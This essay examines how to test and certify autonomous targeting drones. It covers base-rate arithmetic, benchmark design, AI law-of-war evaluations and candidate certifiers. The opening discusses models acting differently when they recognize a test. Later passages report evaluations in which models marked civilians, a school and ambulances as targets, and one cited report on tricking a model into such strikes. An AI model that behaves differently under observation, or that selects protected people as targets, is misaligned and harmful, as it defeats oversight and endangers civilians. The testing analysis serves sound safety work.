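Testers can make exercises harder for the model to recognize by using real recordings, with their gaps, wrong entries and irrelevant messages. Running the model alongside live operations while people make the decisions would also help, but only if nothing in the data reveals that its answers have no effect. Testers should also compare how the model behaves when the data look like an exercise and when they look like a real operation. A difference would be a reason to reject the model, but finding none would not prove that it behaves the same way in war.

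### What an out-of-distribution test would contain

An exit criterion could require a separate test of how the weapon handles unfamiliar conditions, as well as the trials inside its envelope. An opposing team would choose the conditions, which would include deliberate tricks and accidental changes such as dust, a new camera or a different mix of civilian traffic. The team should have time with the weapon first, as the marines did, and be free to change its methods after seeing what works.

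The developer should not know the test conditions in advance. In the experiment with distorted photographs, Li and colleagues retrained one model on the same kinds of distortion used in the test, and its accuracy on the bent vertical lines rose from about 51% to 94%. A drone maker with a leaked test plan could get the same improvement by training on the conditions in the plan, and the drone might be no better at handling other unfamiliar conditions.

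Graders would also have to count the attacks the drone withheld. Suppose three drones each examine 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, 200 with a tank and 800 with only civilian vehicles.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks attacked | 170 | 120 | 0 |
| Tanks left alone | 30 | 80 | 200 |
| Civilian scenes with a wrongful attack | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Civilian scenes left alone | 776 | 798 | 800 |
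| Correct decisions overall | 94.6% | 91.8% | 80% |

Drone A has the best overall score but makes 12 times as many wrongful attacks as drone B. Drone C makes no wrongful attacks because it never fires. A sensible criterion would set a maximum for wrongful attacks and a minimum for tanks attacked, and drone B might be the only one to meet both.

The results should be reported separately for each condition, since a good average could hide the fact that a drone fails whenever there is dust. Graders should also record the drone's confidence in each decision, which would expose a program like the Air Force's. For some scenes, they could erase the vehicle from the recording and check whether the drone still reports a tank.

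Passing would show that the drone had coped with a determined attempt to make it fail. It would not give a bound on the error rate in war, because no team can think of everything an enemy will try. The developer will learn from any failures and train the next version to avoid them, so the team would need new conditions for each version.

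## What a test of target discrimination must measure

A drone over a populated area mostly sees people and objects it must not attack. Suppose 10,000 people and vehicles come into view and 200 of them are lawful targets, a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that the drone's recognition system finds 95% of the targets and has a false positive rate of 1%. It would correctly identify 190 targets, but it would also mistake 98 of the 9,800 non-targets for targets, so about a third of its identifications would be wrong. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would mistake about 10 non-targets for targets, and about 5% of its identifications would be wrong.

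The system's overall accuracy hides this problem. With the 1% false positive rate, it judges 98.9% of the objects correctly, but a system that never identified any target would score 98%. The table shows how the same system performs in places with more or fewer targets.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Overall accuracy (1% false positive rate) | Wrong identifications (1% false positive rate) | Wrong identifications (0.1% false positive rate) |
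|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 98.9% | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 84% | 34% |

As targets become rarer, accuracy rises slightly but a much larger share of the system's identifications are wrong, so overall accuracy can't serve as a criterion for lifting the restriction. A government needs to know the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, and to estimate the base rate of targets where the weapon will fly. For at most 1% of identifications to be wrong at a base rate of 2%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 5,100. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing the system on about 15,000 civilian examples without an error.

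The base rate also falls as a campaign succeeds. If drones destroy everything the system picked out, 10 targets and 9,702 other people and vehicles remain. Suppose the system, with its software unchanged, then examines them again in different light and makes new errors at the same rates. It will pick out nine or ten targets and 97 non-targets, so more than 90% of its identifications will be wrong.

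Targets usually make up a far larger share of what a system encounters in a test than in a war zone. In the earlier example of 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, 200 had a tank, and only 1.6% of drone B's attacks were wrongful. If just 2% of scenes had a tank, about 17% of its attacks would be wrongful. In a simulated air defense game described in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), 70% of the approaching objects were hostile drones, 15% were birds and 15% were civilian drones. Over 240 games, the three models tested attacked at most one bird, but each attacked dozens of civilian drones or more. An error rate averaged over birds and civilian drones would be about half the rate for civilian drones alone, making the models look better than they were at the harder task of telling civilian drones from hostile ones.

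### Recognizing an object and judging its status

This arithmetic holds only if someone knows which 200 objects are lawful targets. Identifying a tank as one is mostly a matter of recognizing it, but a person's status depends on behavior and context. A man with a shovel beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. A soldier lying on the ground may be taking aim, or may be too badly wounded to fight and therefore unlawful to attack. A medic may wear the same uniform as the riflemen around her.

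*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates several errors that can put civilians on a target list. An army may be wrong about which groups the law allows it to attack, or choose an unreliable sign of who belongs to them. The software may misread the sign, or the army may find the wrong person or building, as NATO did when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An image-recognition test checks only whether the software misreads the sign.

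Suppose an army treats anyone carrying a rifle as a fighter. All 200 fighters carry one, but so do 300 herders who guard their animals. Software that recognized rifles perfectly would make no errors on a test of rifle recognition, but 300 of the 500 people it picked out would be civilians.

Wolf's main example is Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. According to a disputed press report that Wolf examines, an operator then checked only that the person was male. This check could not detect that a man had been wrongly proposed as a target.

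Testers also need correct answers to score against, and a person's status is often hard to establish. In staged scenes, testers know who is playing a medic and who is pretending to surrender. For recordings from real wars, several military lawyers could judge each scene independently. If the lawyers disagree after reviewing all the data the system had, holding fire should count as correct, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States is not a party to that protocol, so it would have to adopt the scoring rule as policy.

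Protective emblems such as the red cross are the easiest sign of status to test because they are visible. Yet according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It also explains that aid workers are hard to tell from soldiers because they travel in convoys, sometimes in armored vehicles, and store supplies in guarded compounds. Many display their own organization's logo rather than a protective emblem.

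*A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that machines could detect across several frequencies, and acknowledges that people might misuse it. The emblem could help protect hospitals and ambulances, but it would do little for most civilians, who wear no emblem. A high score on recognizing emblems therefore wouldn't show that a system can recognize civilians.

### What public image sets cover

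Three public collections that researchers often use show how far image labels are from legal status.

| Image set | What it shows | What the labels cover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Radar images from the 1990s | Ten vehicles in the standard test, including tanks, armored carriers, a truck and a bulldozer | People, city streets, ordinary cars |
| xView | Satellite images, released in 2018 | About a million objects in 60 categories, such as buses, ships and buildings | People, battle tanks, any label for schools or hospitals |
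| VisDrone | Drone photographs and video from Chinese cities | Ten categories of people and road vehicles | Soldiers, weapons, any label for medics or the wounded |

In MSTAR's standard test, every image contains one of the ten vehicles, so a program can score 99% without having to decide that an image contains no target. VisDrone separates people who are standing or walking from people in other postures, which is the closest any of the three comes to labeling behavior. But it would put someone sitting on a scooter in the same group as someone lying wounded.

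The collections were built for identifying and locating objects, so these gaps are not really faults. Testers can still use the collections to count false positives. VisDrone's street scenes should contain no battle tanks, so every "tank" that a program reports there is a false positive. This test would not measure how well the program finds real tanks, or how it behaves over a village in eastern Ukraine.

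Even an image set made for a military purpose can leave out the difficult cases. *SAMChat* (2025) uses satellite images labeled by whether they contain a military installation, with air defense missile sites as the positive examples and residential areas as the negative ones. A program could score very well by distinguishing between the two, but its score wouldn't show how it handles a school beside a military compound, as at Minab.

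### Tests of the law of war

Researchers have recently started to test whether frontier models know the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on US rules about war, the use of force and military ethics. The best two averaged 95.4% and the worst 81.1%. But the questions supply the facts. One describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and the model has to choose the rule that applies. A targeting system would have to work out the number of civilians itself. Some other questions have little to do with targeting, including one about an officer's financial disclosure form.

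Models are also good at recognizing openly unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 requests to break the law of war, for instance by helping to target civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them. Such models would probably still accept an order for an attack like the one at Minab, because the order would name a military facility.

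A harder test is to give a model a situation and see whether it identifies the legal problem. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned episodes from wars since 1945 into 136 written scenarios, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Models that identified more legal limits also broke fewer of them, which suggests that most violations came from failing to identify a limit.

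Compressing the small model to run on modest hardware reduced its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. A test of the uncompressed version would not have shown this drop, so testers need to test the exact version that will be deployed.

*WARBENCH* has two weaknesses that matter for an exit criterion. First, three of the nine models being tested also did the grading, by majority vote, using checklists written by military law experts. Second, *WARBENCH* discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember from training, but its more rigorous memory check works only on open models, and the three highest-scoring models are closed.

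A test needs a series of decisions to show how a model behaves as a war continues. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per crisis and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or the crises may have worsened. Drinkall doesn't claim to compare the models with objectively correct answers, so the results show tendencies, not error rates.

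None of these four tests requires a model to look at a scene and work out who is in it.

### Anthropic's test of flight software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests by the company's red team, which studies how people could misuse its models. In one test, five models wrote flight software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle. Each model had 60 launches in each of nine settings. The table gives the share of launches that hit.

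| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Vehicle in a low-contrast color | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The models hit almost no vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or among decoys.

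These figures measure guidance, because the testers had already marked the target in the first camera frame and the software only had to follow it. Even a strike rate of 100% against marked vehicles would not show that the drone could choose the right vehicle. A strike rate also counts a miss that lands in an empty field the same as one that hits a family's car.

The low scores shouldn't be too reassuring. Anthropic calls them a floor because the models had no internet access or human help, and a real drone may carry better cameras. However, the simulated pictures were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier.

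Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to choosing targets. Models read invented social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, then sorted people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. Anthropic scored them with F1, a common measure that combines the share of targets found with the share of identifications that are correct. F1 is a poor measure for a weapon because two systems with the same score can make very different numbers of false identifications. If there are 200 targets, a system that finds 95% of them and is right in 66% of its identifications wrongly picks out about 98 people or vehicles. A system that finds 66% of them and is right in 95% of its identifications wrongly picks out about seven, but both have an F1 of about 0.78.

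### Vals AI's test of target marking

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from the independent model-evaluation company Vals AI, examines what models mark when asked for targets. Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and showed models drone images of it, most of them computer-generated. They also used real satellite images of Minab. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

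EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports some results from a study of 14 models from eight developers. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a military target in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never marked it on the same task. With different wording, those three marked it in 28% to 41% of trials.

The three clean records are weaker evidence than they look, because 32 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 9%, and all 32 concern one site. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of the three models, selected a target in the drone images only 6% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A model that selects so few targets would rarely mark a school even if it couldn't recognize one.

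The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of the satellite trials, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. These figures measure how often each model names a target. Opus 5.5 may be better than Opus 4.5 at telling a school from a barracks and still mark more schools, because it marks targets in more trials.

Jaff and Ozerov write that their study was not meant to measure how accurately the models choose targets, whether their answers obey the law of war, or how well they would do in actual American military work. They also did not ask the models to decide on strikes. EconoTimes reports that Vals considered general-purpose models too slow and too demanding of onboard computing for live targeting at the time. The study is good evidence that models will mark protected people, but "often" is not a false positive rate. The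 Minab figures also don't show whether a human analyst with the same pictures would have done better.

In another of Vals AI's tasks, a model reported whether people were visible in drone images, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. Most models kept reporting after they saw the casualties. A model could have reported accurately every time and civilians would still have died in the simulation, because it had to report only whether people were there. Skill at detection is therefore weak evidence of skill at discrimination.

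### What an adequate benchmark would contain

#### Error rates by protected category

A system's average performance across all non-targets mostly measures how well it handles the most common ones. The results below are invented, but a real system could easily produce similar ones.

| What the scene contains | Scenes | Wrongly selected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
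| Civilians on foot | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Medics and ambulances | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Surrendering soldiers | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Wounded soldiers | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All non-targets | 10,000 | 54 | 0.5% |

The overall error rate of 0.5% would hide the fact that the system selects as targets a quarter of the soldiers who try to surrender. A government should set a maximum error rate for each category and not let a good result in one offset a bad result in another. It also needs to test enough scenes in each category. Even if the system had spared all 50 wounded soldiers, its true error rate for them could be almost 6%.

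#### Realistic base rates

Surrender is rare, so a test with a realistic mix of scenes would contain too few examples of it. Testers can instead measure each category separately, with plenty of scenes, and then calculate the share of wrong identifications for the mix they expect in a particular place. An army that moved from a desert to a city would recalculate that share with new base rates and also test the system in the city.

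The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when targets become rare, which may not hold for people. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A frontier model might be affected too, since a request to mark the targets implies that there are some. The benchmark should therefore include long runs of scenes with no target, for both the machines and the people they are compared with. It should also vary the wording of the request, given how much the wording mattered at Minab.

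#### Credit for holding fire

Johns and colleagues count any refusal as a failure in their test, while Vals AI treats refusals as a safeguard that is mostly missing. Each approach suits its test's purpose, but a criterion for lifting the restriction has to distinguish a system that spares an ambulance because it recognized one from a system that declines the whole task.

Matched pairs of scenes would test target discrimination. In one scene a soldier raises a rifle, and in the other the same soldier, in the same place and light, raises empty hands. Other pairs could show a truck with and without a red cross, or a compound with and without children in the yard. The system gets credit only if it selects the lawful target *and* spares its counterpart. A system that always fires or never fires would score zero, and one that chooses at random would score 25%. A system that relies on the background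 would also fail, because the background is the same in both scenes.

The test should include some scenes where the right response is to refer the decision to a person, such as a missile launcher with a red cross painted on it. A weapon with no radio link can't do that, so its correct response would be to hold fire. As in the test for unfamiliar conditions, graders would also report missed targets.

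#### The people around the system

If a person approves each target, the benchmark must include that person. A reviewer who caught 90% of the 98 wrong identifications and kept all 190 correct ones would cut the share of identifications that were wrong from 34% to about 5%. A reviewer who also kept all the correct ones but caught only 10% of the wrong ones would leave it at 32%. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that testers should examine the model, its data, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work together, because a model that performs acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently in a hurried targeting cell. The paper cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target.

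The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. That would be welcome if the information was as accurate as before, but accuracy has to be measured separately from time.

#### Hidden test data

Test scenes must be withheld from developers and must also be absent from the model's training data. A model trained after February 2026 may have been trained on news reports that the building in Minab was a school. If a future model does not target the building, testers won't be able to tell whether it identified a school from the scene itself or from those reports. The same will be true of any scene that becomes well known.

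Another Anthropic test asked models to work out where people lived from their posts. To check whether the models had memorized the answers, Anthropic also gave them only the users' pseudonyms, and none did better than always guessing New York City. Testers of a targeting system could run a similar check by supplying the date and place of a scene without the picture. If a model could still identify what was there, it would have to be tested on other scenes.

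Keeping test scenarios secret conflicts with usual research practice, which is to publish everything so that others can check it. Li and colleagues plan to release their test environment. That is right for a scientific paper, but later models may then train on the scenarios. For a test used as an exit criterion, testers could publish the method, the grading rules and a small practice set, and keep the rest hidden.

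#### A defense against training to the test

Each time developers learn a score, they also learn something about the test scenes, even if the scenes are hidden. Besides replacing the scenes after every round, testers should limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer used.

Developers will also train their systems to score well under the published rules. If the practice set shows people surrendering with raised hands, the next version will spare people with raised hands, which is an improvement. But people also surrender by dropping their weapons or waving a cloth, and some Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered by following a drone to Ukrainian lines. The hidden set should therefore contain forms of surrender that the practice set leaves out. If a system spares 99% of surrendering soldiers in the practice scenes but only 70% in the hidden ones, it has mostly learned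 the practice scenes, and testers should compare the 70% with the threshold.

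## Who could certify that the condition has been met

Someone has to hold the hidden test scenes, grade the results and sign a statement that a weapon may attack without a person's approval. That certifier needs enough knowledge to judge the evidence, enough independence to report bad news, and the power to block the weapon by refusing to sign. Four kinds of body could act as certifier, and each has at least one serious weakness.

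| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from a yes | What its no can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How it built and trained the system, but little about secret missions | Sales | Stop its own sales, though the military can buy from a competitor |
| The armed service that wants the weapon | The missions, the terrain and the enemy, but little about training | A weapon it asked for | Stop the weapon, unless its leaders overrule its testers |
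| A separate government test office | Test results, plus classified plans if its staff have clearances | Nothing directly, though the defense secretary may control its budget | Whatever the law allows; the US office can delay a weapon but not veto it |
| An outside or international body | What governments and companies choose to show it | Little | Nothing, unless a law or treaty gives it power |

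An armed service is a better judge of some drone failures than of others. Its own troops suffer if a drone misses tanks, breaks down or attacks friendly vehicles, so it has good reason to test for those faults. But the people a drone mistakes for targets are mostly foreign civilians, who have no influence over the service's budget or promotions.

The military services may also try to avoid testers. According to a congressional audit quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), they were "potentially" using a fast-track purchasing route "to avoid operational and live fire testing requirements". Speed is also a legitimate reason to use that route, so this is a warning sign rather than proof. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. That may help the military buy drones faster,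 but a manager whose job is to deliver drones shouldn't also decide whether they are ready.

### What each side cannot see

A developer knows what it trained a model on, so it can tell whether the testers' scenes were in the training data. It also knows how earlier versions failed and whether the model ever behaved differently when it recognized a test. But it usually can't see what an army does with the model on a classified network. It may never learn which camera the army attached, how officers worded their requests or what the weapon hit.

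The military has the opposite problem. Suppose a drone spares every civilian truck in 400 scenes from a test range, but the army doesn't know that the developer trained it on pictures of the same range. The result is weak evidence of how the drone would perform elsewhere, and the army would need the developer's records to find that out. Conversely, if the developer ran all its tests with a good daylight camera and the army fits a cheap thermal one, the developer's error rate no longer applies, but nobody at the company knows that.

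The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, addresses part of this. It defines incidents to include a model's deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action, if the Pentagon did not already know about them. The definition also covers anything for which the secretary decides that "timely notice is necessary", so it is presumably meant to make companies report such behavior. Developers would in turn need reports from the field to fix what goes wrong there.

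A certifier could solve most of this problem if the company had to give it training data records and internal test results, and the military had to give it recordings and its assessments of strikes. Neither would have to show its secrets to the other. A government office suits this role best because its staff can hold security clearances and it can protect trade secrets, as drug regulators do.

### The Pentagon's test office

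The United States has had such an office since 1983, when Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. According to CBS News, lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had no clear and independent view of how its weapons performed in those conditions.

Senator Warren's letter gives two of the cases that led Congress to create the office. The M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam, partly because the Army had changed the gunpowder in its cartridges. The Sergeant York antiaircraft gun did badly in tests, and the Pentagon canceled it in 1985 after spending about $1.8 billion. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, which reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

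By law, a major weapons program can't begin its operational tests until the director approves the test plan, and it can't enter full production until the director has reported on the results. The director can't forbid the purchase, so a secretary can still buy the weapon despite a damning report, but Congress will have received the same report.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, describing some of its work as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and concluding that it slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He also promised that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Warren's office complains that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis justifying the reorganization.

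The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results of these changes. According to its main figures, quoted in the letter from Warren's office, the testing office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and its oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173. That raised the number of programs per civilian post from about two to almost six. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

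Cheap drones could easily escape this office's attention. Only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs were on its list in February 2026, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programs, and an autonomous drone program could well be both.

The office also lost the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed its raw test data. For about two months, officials responsible for overseeing programs could not access the data. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". An undocumented fault is worse for an exit criterion than a known one, because officials can restrict how troops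 use a weapon only if they know where it fails.

By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its public annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes lawmakers' demands for an explanation. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, so members should be able to read future reports even if the public can't find them.

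Congress tried to protect the office by requiring the Pentagon, in the defense policy law for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the director to do the job. The next request would still cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang. According to the Warren letter, the 2025 order had already cut the budget by almost 80%, so the two figures may include some of the same cuts.

This office still has the best design of the four options, since it can see classified plans, sells nothing and answers partly to Congress. But its current staff would struggle to certify an autonomous weapon, because that would require specialists in machine learning as well as drones. The cuts also show that a certifier is not really independent if the department it examines can remove most of its staff with one memo.

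### The larger role in the Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the same office more duties. In June 2026 it voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft defense policy bill for fiscal 2027, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains a section on human oversight of the use of force.

According to Liang, the draft would write the Pentagon's existing senior review into law and add testing criteria. The test office would have to ensure that the weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough "to minimize failures". These criteria describe a good test but don't set a passing score. The office could still set one for each weapon before testing begins, and the law would strengthen its position if a military service objected.

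The draft also requires weapons to be designed so that operators can supervise them and intervene in an attack or end it. Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and whoever controls the weapon must receive adequate monitoring data. Taken literally, these rules would exclude a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its link, because nobody could supervise it or take over. The committee probably doesn't intend this, since Liang writes that it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The final law should make clear whether the rules apply throughout an attack or only while the link works.

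Another rule requires records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An image-recognition program has no logic that a person can read, so the useful record would be the images it processed, the scores it produced and the exact version of its software. Testers could use these records to replay the decision. A drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit the records first, or a second drone would have to collect them.

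The committee also wants a central repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable, because they should be much more common than wrongful attacks. If supervisors in different units each stop a drone from attacking an ambulance, only a shared record would reveal the pattern. But crews may keep quiet if a report can hurt their careers. American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, partly because NASA does not regulate them. A military repository would probably need to be similarly independent of commanders.

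None of this appears to be law as of early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government waste and misconduct. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the last action on the bill as the July 23 withdrawal of a motion to take it up. By September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, possibly with the committee's draft as the Senate's position.

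On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong limits. No agreed text seems to have come out since. The test office's funding is also undecided, because the Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Congress could give the office the new duties without the staff to perform them.

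### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

A test office with too few people may let manufacturers do part of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this by authorizing employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. The makers know their aircraft best, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check everything itself.

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots, relying on a single sensor at a time. Early documents for the FAA described a system that could move the tail's control surface by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

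The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

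The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, when the agency's analysts estimated that an uncorrected fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Instead, it warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. So an independent certifier with good evidence and full legal power can still fail to withhold approval, especially when doing so would ground hundreds of aircraft.

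Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with them can be fined. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a decision about a critical new design.

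The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. While that restriction was in force, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The reforms had concentrated on design, but this was a manufacturing fault. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency.

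A weapons certifier could copy most of these changes. Military requirements for human judgment rest on similar assumptions about reaction times, such as how quickly a supervisor can stop a mistaken attack, and the certifier should measure those times itself. But foreign regulators can also ground an aircraft, whereas nobody outside the country that owns an autonomous weapon can ground it. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did, and European regulators demanded their own review before it could return to service.

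### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest thing to an international rule on certification. It requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined, but it has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

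For a rifle, the lawyers mainly ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or can't be aimed at a particular target. They don't need to test whether it can distinguish soldiers from farmers, because the person holding it does that. In an autonomous weapon, the software makes part of that distinction, so the lawyers can't answer the legal question without the weapon's error rates, which have to come from testers. Since the law sets no maximum for those rates, two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

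Each country reviews its own weapons, and no foreign body checks the conclusion. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular review procedure. The protocol does not require governments to publish their reviews, and they rarely do. The US Army published its review of a combat shotgun in 1997, but little about a shotgun needs to be kept secret. A full review of a drone's recognition software might show an enemy how to fool it.

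Reviews also differ in quality, even among countries that can truthfully say they have met their obligation. Sweden's reviewers have included doctors and weapons engineers as well as lawyers, while a small defense ministry may have a single lawyer who relies on the manufacturer's brochure.

### Outside and international bodies

International inspectors have worked in secret places before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, a job that ended in 2023. During surprise inspections, a government may cover sensitive equipment as long as it shows in another way that it is complying.

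Software is harder to inspect than an empty shell because an army could change a drone's program an hour after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and check it again later. They would still have to know what the program does, and few governments would let foreigners test it.

An international body could more realistically inspect the certifiers. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits each country's aviation authority but doesn't certify aircraft. Auditors could ask whether a country has a test office separate from the buyers, how many specialists the office employs, whether it has ever rejected a weapon, and who can overrule it. Most of the answers would reveal little about any weapon. A country could deceive the auditors, but it would at least have to describe its procedure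 publicly.

Domestic outside experts with security clearances could also certify that the condition has been met. The Institute for Defense Analyses came close to filling this role, since it had the raw data and did not build the weapons. Its contract for the test office's work ended in 2025 after Hegseth's order, so outside experts may also need legal protection.

### What the certifier would sign

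The certifier should sign a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. A commander needs to know where and for what a drone is reliable, so a bare statement that it is "reliable enough" would be useless. A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that people can check, and it records the assumptions behind each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

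A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". More than 40% of the hazards it identified had been left open, and many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. Britain then set up a military aviation regulator separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

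The developer can draft the argument that the condition has been met, since it knows the system, but it shouldn't approve the final version. The certifier should pay a second team to look for flaws in the argument, and should refuse to sign while any serious hazard remains unresolved.

### An illustration: armored vehicles in a cleared area

*The following safety case is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and no government or company has proposed it.*

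An army wants to use its drone against tanks and other armored vehicles in a strip of open farmland that civilians have left. The drone may hunt only in daylight, only inside the strip and for at most 20 minutes after launch. The main claim is that it will attack a civilian vehicle on fewer than 1 in 5,000 missions.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The strip contains no civilian vehicles at launch, and none will enter for 20 minutes | Continuous surveillance, road closures, and exercises in which a team has to find hidden vehicles | The army |
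| If a civilian vehicle is there anyway, the drone will almost always spare it | Hidden test scenes and live trials, with separate results for each type of vehicle | The test office |
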